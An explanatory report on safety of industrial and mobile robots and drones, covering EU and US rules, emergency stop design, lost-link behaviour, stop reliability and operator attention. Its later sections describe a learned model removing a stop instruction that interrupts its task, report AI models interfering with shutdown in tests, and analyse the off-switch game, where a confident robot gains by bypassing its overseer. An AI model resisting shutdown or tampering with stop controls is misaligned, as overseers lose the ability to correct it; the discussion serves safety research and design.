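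Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should, in principle, no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This saves manufacturers work, and workers lose little if the Commission copies the substance of the AI Act's Article 14. Until it does, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping and supervision will apply to robots, but those rules contain nothing like Article 14's provision on automation bias.

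The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. These products include equipment for explosive atmospheres, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* still lists as fully covered by the AI Act. Software that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown can be a safety component of such equipment. If the equipment needs an outside assessment, Article 14 will apply to that software directly, while machinery law covers the same robot's system for detecting people. An oil company may therefore have to follow two sets of rules for one robot, although the amendment was meant to remove such overlap.

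The European Parliament and Council also let manufacturers keep selling a model of high-risk AI that does not meet the new requirements if it was lawfully on the market before the new date and its design does not change significantly. A robot bought in 2029 may therefore contain AI that never had to comply with Article 14.

### What ISO 10218 covers

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set out what a machine must achieve, and technical standards describe ways to achieve it. Standards are usually voluntary, but if the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

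The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers and covers the robot itself. Part 2 is for integrators and covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the cell around them. The new edition is more explicit about how reliable safety functions must be. These are functions, such as stop circuits, whose failure would raise the risk of harm. The new edition also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with workers, including limits on how hard a robot may press against a person.

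ISO 10218 covers only manipulators, which are programmable arms that move tools or objects. A four-legged robot that carries only a camera therefore falls outside the standard. If an integrator adds an arm, the standard becomes relevant to the arm but does not cover the hazards of the robot's mobility. Part 2 also excludes the special hazards of nuclear sites and explosive atmospheres, so an ISO 10218 certificate gives the operator of an offshore platform or a nuclear plant few of the answers they need.

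ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as the wheeled vehicles that carry pallets around a warehouse. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, including those that combine a mobile base with an arm. Neither solves the problem that a legged robot may fall on somebody when it loses power. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Without a finished standard, a manufacturer has to justify much more of the design through its own risk assessment, and a buyer will find it harder to compare robots.

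### The American approach

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those that require guards on dangerous machines or require workers to isolate a machine from its energy sources before servicing it. It can also use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

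Most of the detailed requirements come from voluntary standards. ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, was updated in 2025 to match the international standard. An employer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring R15.06, but OSHA can cite it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. Customers can also demand compliance in their contracts, so robot makers are under more pressure to follow the standards than the word "voluntary" suggests.

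After the scaffolder's accident, OSHA could cite more than one company. Its policy for shared worksites distinguishes several kinds of employer, including the one whose workers were exposed to the hazard, which here would be the contractor, and the one that controlled the site, which would be the plant. In 2025, the maximum fine for one serious violation was only $16,550. The scaffolder would normally receive workers' compensation through his employer and, in exchange, could not sue that employer for negligence. He could still sue the integrator or the manufacturer under state product liability law.

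European law therefore puts more of the burden on the manufacturer before the sale, while American law puts more on the employer in the workplace and on the courts after an injury. The European approach is better suited to defects that plant staff cannot see, such as an error in a robot's detection software. It would have helped the scaffolder less, because the main faults were in the installation and the route planning, and because both systems depend on someone at the plant noticing that two jobs are in the same place.

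### Whether industry requires a human in the loop

Most of the rules for industrial robots do not require a person to approve each action, although people sometimes contrast these robots with weapons by claiming that industry requires a human in the loop. The Machinery Regulation generally requires a deliberate human act to start a machine, but it allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee and interrupt high-risk AI. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions. ISO 10218 and the American rules focus on guards, detection, safe speeds and reliable stops.

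One exception is a machine that has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled. The European Parliament and Council's text usually requires that its hazardous functions work only while the operator keeps operating a control. The machine stops when the operator lets go, so the operator is in the loop. A permit to work also requires human approval, but for a whole job rather than each step the robot takes.

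Requiring approval of each action would often make people less safe. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and an operator who had to approve every step of a night round would soon stop paying attention. Approval would not have helped the scaffolder, because any operator would have approved the robot's next step along a corridor that looked empty. A shorter stopping distance or a different route would have prevented the injury to his leg.

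Safeguards work less well when the danger comes from what the robot does to the plant. If the robot uses its new arm to close the wrong valve when nobody is nearby, the system for detecting people will not respond, and an emergency stop would leave the valve closed while pressure builds up behind it. Machinery law does not generally require a person to approve such an action, but the duty holder should require approval and can make it a condition of the permit.

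## Building and testing a stop that works

Anyone who presses a stop button relies on decisions that engineers made long before. The engineers chose how the machine comes to rest and what it does if the radio fails, but they may not have provided a way to tell when the stop itself is broken.

In July 2019 the Australian company Alauda flew the Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram drone with four propellers, in front of about 200 guests at an aerodrome in southern England. Before take-off, the crew successfully tested the drone's "kill switch", a separate radio system for stopping the motors. About 65 seconds into the flight, the pilot lost control. A colleague tried the kill switch, but it did not work. The drone climbed to around 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. It crashed 40 metres from occupied houses but injured nobody.

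Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) that the company had built the drone to no recognisable standard. But the worst faults in the kill switch were design choices that a much more careful manufacturer could also have made.

### A person or a sensor

Unlike an emergency stop, a protective stop is triggered automatically by a safeguard, such as a sensor. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both, and the emergency stop must be independent. A pressure mat on the floor, for example, can trigger a protective stop when somebody steps on it. Microsoft requires such a mat to detect 30 kilograms on a disc 8 centimetres wide and to respond within about a tenth of a second.

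A pressure-sensitive mat can trigger a protective stop faster than any person could react, but it detects only weight. A person can also respond to smoke, a shout or a slipping load by pressing the emergency stop. The protective stop therefore suits dangers that the designers foresaw, and the emergency stop is needed for any others.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) covers emergency stops in more detail than the Machinery Regulation does. The standard requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop not interfere with functions that protect people, such as releasing someone trapped by the machine. The design must also let people press the button without first considering the consequences, which is demanding because the designer has to consider them all in advance.

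Each button should normally stop the whole machine. ISO allows exceptions, for example when stopping all the linked machinery at once would create new hazards, but people must then be able to tell which machinery each button stops. This is easy to get wrong with mobile robots. A worker who sees a robot walking towards a colleague may hit the nearest red button on the wall and stop only the conveyor next to it.

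### Cutting the power or slowing down first

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes how the company's arms use them. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it slows down under control and loses power once it has stopped. In category 2, it also stops under control, but the power stays on.

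An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop is better suited to a pause in normal work, because a controller error could start the motors again. The effects of stopping differ considerably between machines.

| Machine | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes clamp the joints at once, and the arm may swing off its path | The arm slows along its path, then the brakes hold it | The arm holds still and can quickly resume |
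| Legged robot | The robot drops where it stands | The robot sits down, then loses power | The robot stands and keeps balancing |
| Wheeled vehicle | The vehicle coasts or skids, depending on its brakes | The vehicle brakes while it can still steer, then parks | The vehicle waits with its motor on |

For an arm, the choice depends mostly on the load. Category 0 stops the arm sooner, but a sudden stop can throw a heavy part out of the gripper. Cutting power to a magnetic gripper also drops the part. ISO therefore notes that brakes and magnetic grips may need to keep working after an emergency stop.

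Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the guide to Spot's software stop, lists both "cut", which cuts motor power immediately, and "settle then cut", which lets the robot sit down first. Settling matters most on stairs or near a person the robot could fall on, but it depends on the leg-control software, which may be what has failed. A sensible design gives the robot a second or two to sit down, then cuts the power whether or not it has finished.

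A vehicle needs the same kind of deadline for a different reason. If the brakes need power, a category 0 stop on a slope lets the vehicle roll downhill. Engineers can prevent this with spring-loaded brakes, which power holds open and which engage when power is lost. At high speed, however, locked wheels may make the vehicle skid, so a controlled stop is safer as long as the controller works.

### The switch that a worker must hold

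Sometimes a worker has to stand within reach of a moving robot arm, for example to teach it a new task. Guards can't protect the worker there, so the worker holds a portable control with an enabling switch. The arm can move only while the worker keeps the switch in its middle position. A startled worker may either release the switch or squeeze it harder, and OSHA explains that the American standard requires the robot to stop in both cases.

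The arm must also move no faster than 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, it travels 12.5 centimetres in the half-second a worker might take to let go of the switch. For testing a program at full speed with the guards open, *Industrial robots*, a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), requires both the switch and a protected position for the worker, with at least half a metre between the fence and the robot.

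Someone who walks beside a legged robot can use the same kind of switch, but letting go should make the robot sit down, not drop. On a fast vehicle, letting go should apply the brakes but keep the steering working. If the operator is in another building, a handheld switch is not enough, because the link can fail while the operator is still holding the switch. The robot also needs a way to detect that it has lost contact.

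### A stop triggered by silence

A wireless stop can work in two ways. The operator can send a message that makes the robot stop, or the operator's device can keep sending messages that allow the robot to move. If the link breaks, the first kind fails without anyone noticing, while the second kind stops the robot.

Spot's software stop is of the second kind. Boston Dynamics describes the sequence:

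1. A program sets how many devices the robot should expect and how long each may stay silent.
2. Each device registers with the robot.
3. The robot sends a device a number, and the device must reply with every binary digit reversed, so that 1010 becomes 0101.
4. A correct reply resets that device's timer. It also indicates whether the motors may run, or whether the robot should settle or cut its power.
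5. If any device stays silent beyond its limit, the robot turns off its motors.

The reversed number shows that the program is still running. A tablet that has frozen with its radio on cannot produce the right answer, and a wrong answer does not reset the timer. However, the exchange does not show that anyone is holding the tablet. If the operator leaves the tablet unattended, it will continue to allow the robot to walk.

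To trigger Alauda's kill switch, a crew member had to type a command on a laptop, and a transmitter hanging from its USB cable sent the command to the drone. The system sent no signal back, so the crew could not know during the flight whether it was still in contact. The engineers had wired the relay (an electrically operated switch) so that the drone kept its power if the kill switch failed, because they didn't want such a fault to cause the loss of a drone. The AAIB preferred the opposite wiring, with which the fault would have brought the drone down in an area cleared of people.

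A stop triggered by loss of messages, which the AAIB prefers, will sometimes stop a healthy machine. Suppose a tablet sends the robot five messages a second and the radio loses 1% of them at random. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, the robot stops whenever two messages in a row go missing, which happens about 1.8 times an hour. With a timeout of 0.7 seconds, it stops only when three in a row go missing, which happens about once in 56 hours. However, a robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel another 20 centimetres before reacting.

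That is a good trade-off, but real messages do not go missing at random. A steel door can block every message for ten seconds, so the duty holder should measure the signal along the actual route. Otherwise, staff will probably prevent unwanted stops by lengthening the timeout until it is useless. Spot accepts a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, for its main stop device. Since software version 3.3, it can also run with no stop device registered at all. That may be acceptable for a robot alone behind a fence, but it is hard to justify in a corridor that people use.

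### When standing still is dangerous

Stopping the motors does not always put a machine in its safe state. A drone may need to land, hover or fly back. A robot holding up a heavy part needs to keep holding it. If a robot has closed the wrong valve, somebody in the control room must be able to reopen it without the robot. On an oil rig, losing power and contact can even trigger the well to close. ISO exempts machines from the emergency stop rules if such a stop would not reduce the risk.

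The safe state also depends on where the machine is. The Airspeeder was designed to keep its last throttle setting and level itself if it lost its control signal, which gave the pilot time to regain control. The crew would clear people out of the way and use the kill switch only if the pilot could not regain control. The AAIB thought an automatic motor cut as soon as the link failed would have been safer, because the drone would then have fallen inside the display area. An automatic cut above the guests could have killed someone. No single setting is right in both places, so a drone of this weight should at least be able to descend under control, for example by landing automatically or using a parachute.

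This makes a drone's kill switch harder to use than a factory's red button. The person holding it has to check what is under the drone before pressing, and ISO wants designers to spare people such decisions in an emergency. An automatic landing comes much closer to what ISO asks for, because pressing the button is then nearly always better than waiting.

### What to do when the link is lost

The main options for lost-link behaviour are to halt, to return, to continue and, for a weapon, to abort the attack.

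| Choice | Where it works well | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | A ground robot on a flat, empty floor | The robot blocks an escape route or stops where nobody can retrieve it |
| Return | A known route that has stayed clear | The robot has lost its position, or somebody has since blocked the way |
| Continue | A short task that is safe without supervision | The machine keeps going after the task has stopped being safe |
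| Abort the attack | A weapon that can still turn away | The weapon has no safe place to go with a live warhead |

A drone needs working navigation to return, and navigation may fail together with the link or before it. The AAIB recounts an earlier accident in which a compass error switched a commercial drone to manual flight. By the time the pilot realised that the drone was not responding to the command to return, it was out of sight. It drifted until it hit the roof of a house.

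Continuing can be worse if the machine has plenty of fuel. In May 2020 the operators of a 25-kilogram experimental aircraft lost control of it in Latvia while it had enough fuel for 90 hours of flight. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search, and searchers found the aircraft in a tree 13 days after the flight.

A robot can also try several actions in turn, as in Boston Dynamics' sample policy, which starts the walk back after 15 seconds. But each program can give the robot a separate set of instructions with its own timer, and Boston Dynamics adds a set automatically when a stop device registers. If that device has a timeout of 9 seconds, the robot turns off its motors before the walk back can begin. An engineer who tested each setting separately would miss this. The only reliable check is to cut the link while the robot is on its real route and watch what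 it does.

A weapon that loses its link should abort its attack before deciding where to go. A drone can turn away from the target at once, then return, land or destroy itself over empty ground. Armies that face heavy jamming, as in Ukraine, may refuse this rule. They could at least allow a drone only a few seconds after losing its link to finish attacking a target that a person has already confirmed.

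### Recalling or destroying a weapon

A recall brings the weapon back unharmed, but it needs a working link, enough fuel and a place to land. An army can also build a weapon to neutralise itself after a set time. This needs no link, so it still works when recall has failed, but it may happen too late to save people in the weapon's path.

States have already agreed how quickly and reliably one kind of weapon must disable itself. Under the 1996 version of the UN's protocol on mines, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must deactivate the rest so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A loitering drone would need much shorter times, but the same combination is useful because the battery will eventually run down even if the destructive charge fails to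 go off.

Flight termination is the most drastic method. On test ranges, missiles and large drones carry a separate system that can shut off the engine or destroy the vehicle if it heads somewhere dangerous. *FTS Commonality*, a US military standard for these systems, covers radio receivers, shutdown valves and autonomous units, which can end the flight without a command from the ground. It also covers testing the parts under the conditions they will meet in use. In combat, an enemy who obtained the code for the radio receiver could bring down the weapon.

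American rules for space launches show how reliable such a system needs to be. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an analysis predicting that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The newer rules vary the standard with the danger. In guidance in the Federal Register (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration accepts a less reliable type of system when a failure in flight could be expected to cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties, or at most one for every hundred such failures. Worse consequences require the more reliable type. The same principle would make sense for armed drones, with a stricter standard for a weapon that flies near a town than for one over open sea.

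### How far the machine travels before it stops

Even a perfect stop takes time. The distance a machine covers after something goes wrong is:

distance = speed × (human delay + link delay + machine delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second. The operator takes 1.2 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the link adds 0.3 seconds and the robot's electronics add 0.5. The total delay is 2 seconds, during which the robot travels 2 metres. If it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres, so it travels 2.25 metres in total before stopping.

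Halving the delay would shorten this robot's stopping distance by a metre, while doubling its braking force would shorten it by only 12.5 centimetres. A protective stop doesn't depend on the human or the link, so it might have a delay of only 0.2 seconds and stop the robot in 0.45 metres. A plant therefore cannot rely on a remote operator to protect somebody who steps out in front of a robot.

A faster robot needs more distance to stop. At 2 metres a second, the same robot with the same operator travels 4 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking, 5 in all. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and with these figures it exceeds the distance lost to delay above 8 metres a second. Engineers designing a fast vehicle therefore have to work on the brakes as well as the delay.

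If an order to abort takes 2 seconds to have any effect, a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres in that time. If it can then accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, it needs roughly another 2 seconds, and another 60 metres, to miss its aim point by 20 metres. The operator must therefore see the problem at least 4 seconds before impact, and a 20-metre miss may not protect a bystander from the explosion.

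A drone that falls when its motors stop keeps moving forward until it lands, so its stopping distance depends on how long it falls. At 11 metres a second, the limit set by its permit, the Airspeeder would fall from a height of 20 metres in about 2 seconds and travel about 22 metres forward. The AAIB calculated that when the drone reached the edge of the display area, the crew would have had at most 2.1 seconds to react if it was to come down inside the safety buffer, and 4.8 seconds before it might hit the platform where the guests stood.

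The company's calculation included no time for anyone to react. The drone also broke its speed limit and reached 25 metres a second. At that speed it would have travelled 50 metres during the fall alone, more than the width of the buffer. A reaction time of 2.1 seconds brings the total to more than 100 metres. A mission plan should use the highest speed the machine can reach, unless something other than the pilot's self-restraint enforces a lower one.

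### How often the stop itself fails

A broken stop can go unnoticed for months, because the robot works normally without it. Engineers therefore grade a safety function by the chance that it fails when somebody needs it. The standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels for rarely used functions. At level 1, the function fails less than once in 10 demands. The limit falls to once in 100 at level 2, once in 1,000 at level 3 and once in 10,000 at level 4. Machine builders often use the scale in ISO 13849-1 instead, which runs from a to e and is based on dangerous failures per hour.

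Suppose a stop develops a hidden, dangerous fault once in a million hours on average, and the staff test it once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that the stop has failed by the end of the year is about 0.88%. An emergency may come at any point in the year, so the average chance that the stop is already broken is half that, about 0.4%, which puts the stop in level 2. If a company has 200 such robots and each needs its emergency stop once a year, the company should expect nearly one failed stop a year.

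Testing every month instead of every year would cut the average chance of failure to about 0.04%, and it costs much less than designing a better circuit. But testing helps only if it finds the fault. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of the possible faults, which stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The average chance of failure then rises from about 0.4% to 0.8%, because the missed tenth adds as much risk as all the other faults together.

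The Airspeeder's crew tested its kill switch this way, on the ground and close to the transmitter. The day before, they had carried the control box to the edges of the area to test the range of the flight-control radio, but they did not test the range of the kill switch. They also tested the box outside the drone, whose aluminium frame might have weakened the signal. After the crash, investigators reattached the parts that had come loose from the kill switch, and it worked every time. They could not establish exactly why the pilot had lost control, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder.

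A second, independent stop adds less protection than it might seem to, because some faults disable both stops at once. With the figures above, two stops that fail independently would both be broken about 0.003% of the time. If 5% of faults disable both, the figure is about 0.02%, nearly ten times as high. The Airspeeder's kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, but it sat in the same box as the flight controller. That box had been in another Airspeeder that landed hard the day before, and nobody inspected it before the second flight.

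The company's safety assessment listed 22 hazards. It rated a radio link failure "improbable" and did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed too. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had approved the flight without inspecting the drone, has since updated its method for assessing such risks.

Calculations like these depend on an estimated failure rate, which engineers can check by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the stop fails once during testing, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

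At one trial a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which a robot maker can easily manage. Making them independent is harder. Pressing one button on one robot 3,000 times in a warm laboratory is weak evidence of how a different robot will stop on an icy platform with a low battery. The trials should cover many units, full speed, the heaviest load, slopes and the edge of radio range. Testers should also freeze the operator's program and unplug the transmitter, measure the stopping distance each time, and check that resetting the stop doesn't restart the robot. If a stop system destroys the machine it stops, thousands of full trials are impractical, so engineers must test the components and calculate the reliability of the whole system.

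### Robots steered by learned models

More and more robots use a learned model, a neural network that turns camera images and other readings into movements. Nobody wrote its rules line by line, so nobody can list everything it might do. If the stop command is only another input to the model, such as a spoken "stop", the robot stops only if the model responds correctly. The model may never have been trained on a similar voice over that much noise, and in an emergency its behaviour may be what has gone wrong.

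The stop must therefore bypass the model and act directly on the motors' power, or on a simple controller between the model and the motors. Industrial arms already work this way. OSHA describes a limiting device, independent of the robot's programs, that stops all motion if the robot goes beyond its permitted space. Because the stop doesn't depend on the model, the 3,000 trials also remain valid when somebody retrains the model.

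A stop is harder to build for legged robots, because the model may also keep the robot upright. If it does, the robot falls over when the stop cuts out the model. The maker can provide a separate, simpler program that sits the robot down, or give the model a fixed time to do so before an independent circuit cuts the power. With the second option, the robot may still fall on somebody, but it cannot carry on walking.

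The model must also be unable to change the stop's settings, so its access rights should exclude them. Boston Dynamics lets client programs add or remove lost-link instructions at any time, which is convenient for developers. But a learned model running as a client program could remove an instruction that was interrupting its task. It could do this without any wish to escape control, because a model that has learned to finish its rounds may treat an unwanted stop as an obstacle.

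### The off-switch game

Some researchers have asked whether designers could give a robot a reason not to interfere with its stop control. A machine with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan without consulting the person, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

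Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always chooses correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch working. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a fully rational person, a robot in this game never gains by disabling the switch, and loses by doing so if it is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad.

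The result depends on the person being a good enough judge. If the person in the example chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3 points, still more than acting at once. At 40% the two are equal, and above 40% the robot does better by ignoring the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

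A confident robot tolerates even fewer mistakes from the person supervising it. If it is 95% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 points. Waiting for the decision of a person who is right nine times out of ten is worth 8.5, so the robot bypasses someone whose judgement most plant managers would accept. This is a serious weakness, because a robot is most dangerous when it is confident and wrong.

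The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the person and that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the second assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code was written for, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

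| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should agree only on the new system, because on the old one the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The average result is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 points. The best strategy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though both sides want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational.

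Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the user has all the information it has. When the user has only some of that information, giving them more can make the best assistant defer less often, so better displays do not guarantee more deference. A robot with gas sensors and a map of the whole plant will often have information that its operator lacks.

Other proposals don't rely on the robot's uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, an agent that has no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a method by Nayebi that ranks the agent's goals in a strict order and provably meets the criteria for accepting correction. Such proofs apply to agents whose objectives have been specified exactly. Developers of learned models mostly shape behaviour through training, and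 can't simply write in a goal or a degree of doubt. *The Veto Variable* also mentions Paul Christiano's argument that training could reward deference and penalise avoiding shutdown until deference becomes stable. This is closer to what developers can do, but they would still have to test whether it had worked.

A circuit that cuts power to the motors works without these assumptions, provided that the robot cannot tamper with it or prevent people from using it. It lets the person overrule the robot every time, even when the robot is right. In the file example, always asking loses the user 0.75 points on average, and plant operators who want a dependable stop have to accept some loss of this kind.

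## Keeping the operator able to intervene

A reliable stop circuit is no use if the operator doesn't trigger it in time. Operators' attention lapses, or they trust the machine too much. Some have lost the skill to take over, and others see the danger but hesitate because stopping would delay the work. Experiments suggest that operators fail far more often than stop circuits do, though most of these experiments are small and many use simulators.

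### Noticing that something is wrong

*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a US Army experiment with robot vehicles in a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. The task had three parts: detecting a possible target and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and choosing a response under the rules of engagement. In manual mode, a person did all three. In autonomous mode, the machine did all three, but the person could override the identification and the response. In shared mode, the person identified the objects and the machine did the rest.

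Operators steering the robot manually detected possible targets and stopped the robot 37% of the time. The success rate was 67% with autonomy and 58% in the shared mode. Someone busy steering a robot is therefore a poor safeguard against the unexpected, which is another reason to give the robot a protective stop. But even autonomy failed a third of the time. The difference between autonomy and the shared mode is hard to interpret, because the machine did the detecting in both and Barnes and colleagues don't give the number of participants. People were more useful for identifying what the machine had found, except when their workload was high.

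Steering can take up nearly all of an operator's attention. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe run by KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency service. In the main mission, an operator in a control truck drove a robot through a closed door, used its arm to put an object the size of an AA battery into a shielded container, and drove out again. A second robot followed to provide an outside view.

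Three trainees took about 65 minutes on average, and two of them needed guidance from a safety spotter near the robot to get it out. In a real accident, radiation could keep the spotter away. The robots had no autonomy, and the operators made more and more unnecessary movements as they tired. Chiou and colleagues, who took part as trainees, say the main obstacle was the demand on the operator's attention, caused by narrow camera views, poor lighting and an arm that was hard to control. Three trainees are too few for a reliable failure rate, but an operator under that much strain has little attention left for deciding whether to stop.

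Automating the steering frees the operator's attention but also gives them less reason to stay attentive. Cowen and Williams blame complacency on monotony, fatigue and long periods of stable running with few critical decisions. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a "lumberjack" pattern, in which more automation improves routine work but makes people much worse at noticing and reacting to failures.

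Even after a warning, people need time to understand what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The mean takeover time in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A designer who allows three seconds, roughly the average, will leave many people with too little time.

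### Trusting the machine too much or too little

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice from a machine, using a sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft. After most answers, they received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

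People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 19% among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% among those with some familiarity, and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Deference also varied with participants' confidence in their own ability. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Deferring was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

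In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across the easier trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but the two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates (44.4% and 45.1% of trials). Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public an 18.2% chance.

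This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. Those may be the most important errors for someone holding a stop button.

Experience doesn't necessarily prevent errors caused by automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The paper also discusses the bias in connection with the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. Distrusting a system can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly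 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Losing practice and drowning in alarms

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while they lose the skill to deal with it. An operator who takes over only when the robot is in trouble therefore has to do the most difficult driving with little practice.

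A poor display makes it harder for the operator to take over. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO group on unmanned vehicles, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) warn of a "keyhole perspective", in which limited sensors or a slow link show the operator only part of the scene. They also warn that any abnormal situation will overload operators who rely almost fully on automation.

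Robots can send requests for help, but the operator may then receive too many. False alarms make this worse, because people learn to ignore a system that keeps raising them. Yet in an experiment that Barnes and colleagues describe, people searched for targets better with a software assistant prone to false alarms than with one prone to missing problems. They could check a false alarm with a glance at the map, but with the assistant that missed problems they had to keep checking the map themselves. A few false alarms are acceptable if the operator can dismiss each one in a second, but an alarm that takes three menus to check is much more likely to go unanswered.

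### How many robots one person can supervise

A standard estimate depends on how long a robot can be left alone and how long each intervention takes:

number of robots = 1 + time left alone ÷ time per intervention

If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 20 seconds, one operator can handle 1 + 60 ÷ 20 = 4 robots. The operator spends 20 seconds on each robot in turn and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

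This schedule leaves no time to rest or think. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the example needs 20 seconds in every 80, or 25% of the operator's time. Two robots take 50% and three take 75%, so the 70% limit allows only two.

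The estimate also assumes that the robots ask for help one at a time. If all four raise an alarm together, the last waits 60 seconds, and if it keeps walking at 0.75 metres a second, it covers 45 metres in that time. Suppose instead that the alarms come at random, with the same averages of 60 and 20 seconds. Standard queueing theory, assuming that both times vary widely, gives these results:

| Robots | Alarms that have to wait | Average wait over all alarms |
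|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 65% | 21 seconds |

Real alarms can be harder to handle than randomly timed ones, because one cause can set off several together. A failed radio mast or a sudden snowstorm may affect every robot at once, just when each intervention takes longest. A plant should therefore work out how many robots can safely wait for help, as well as how many the operator can serve on average.

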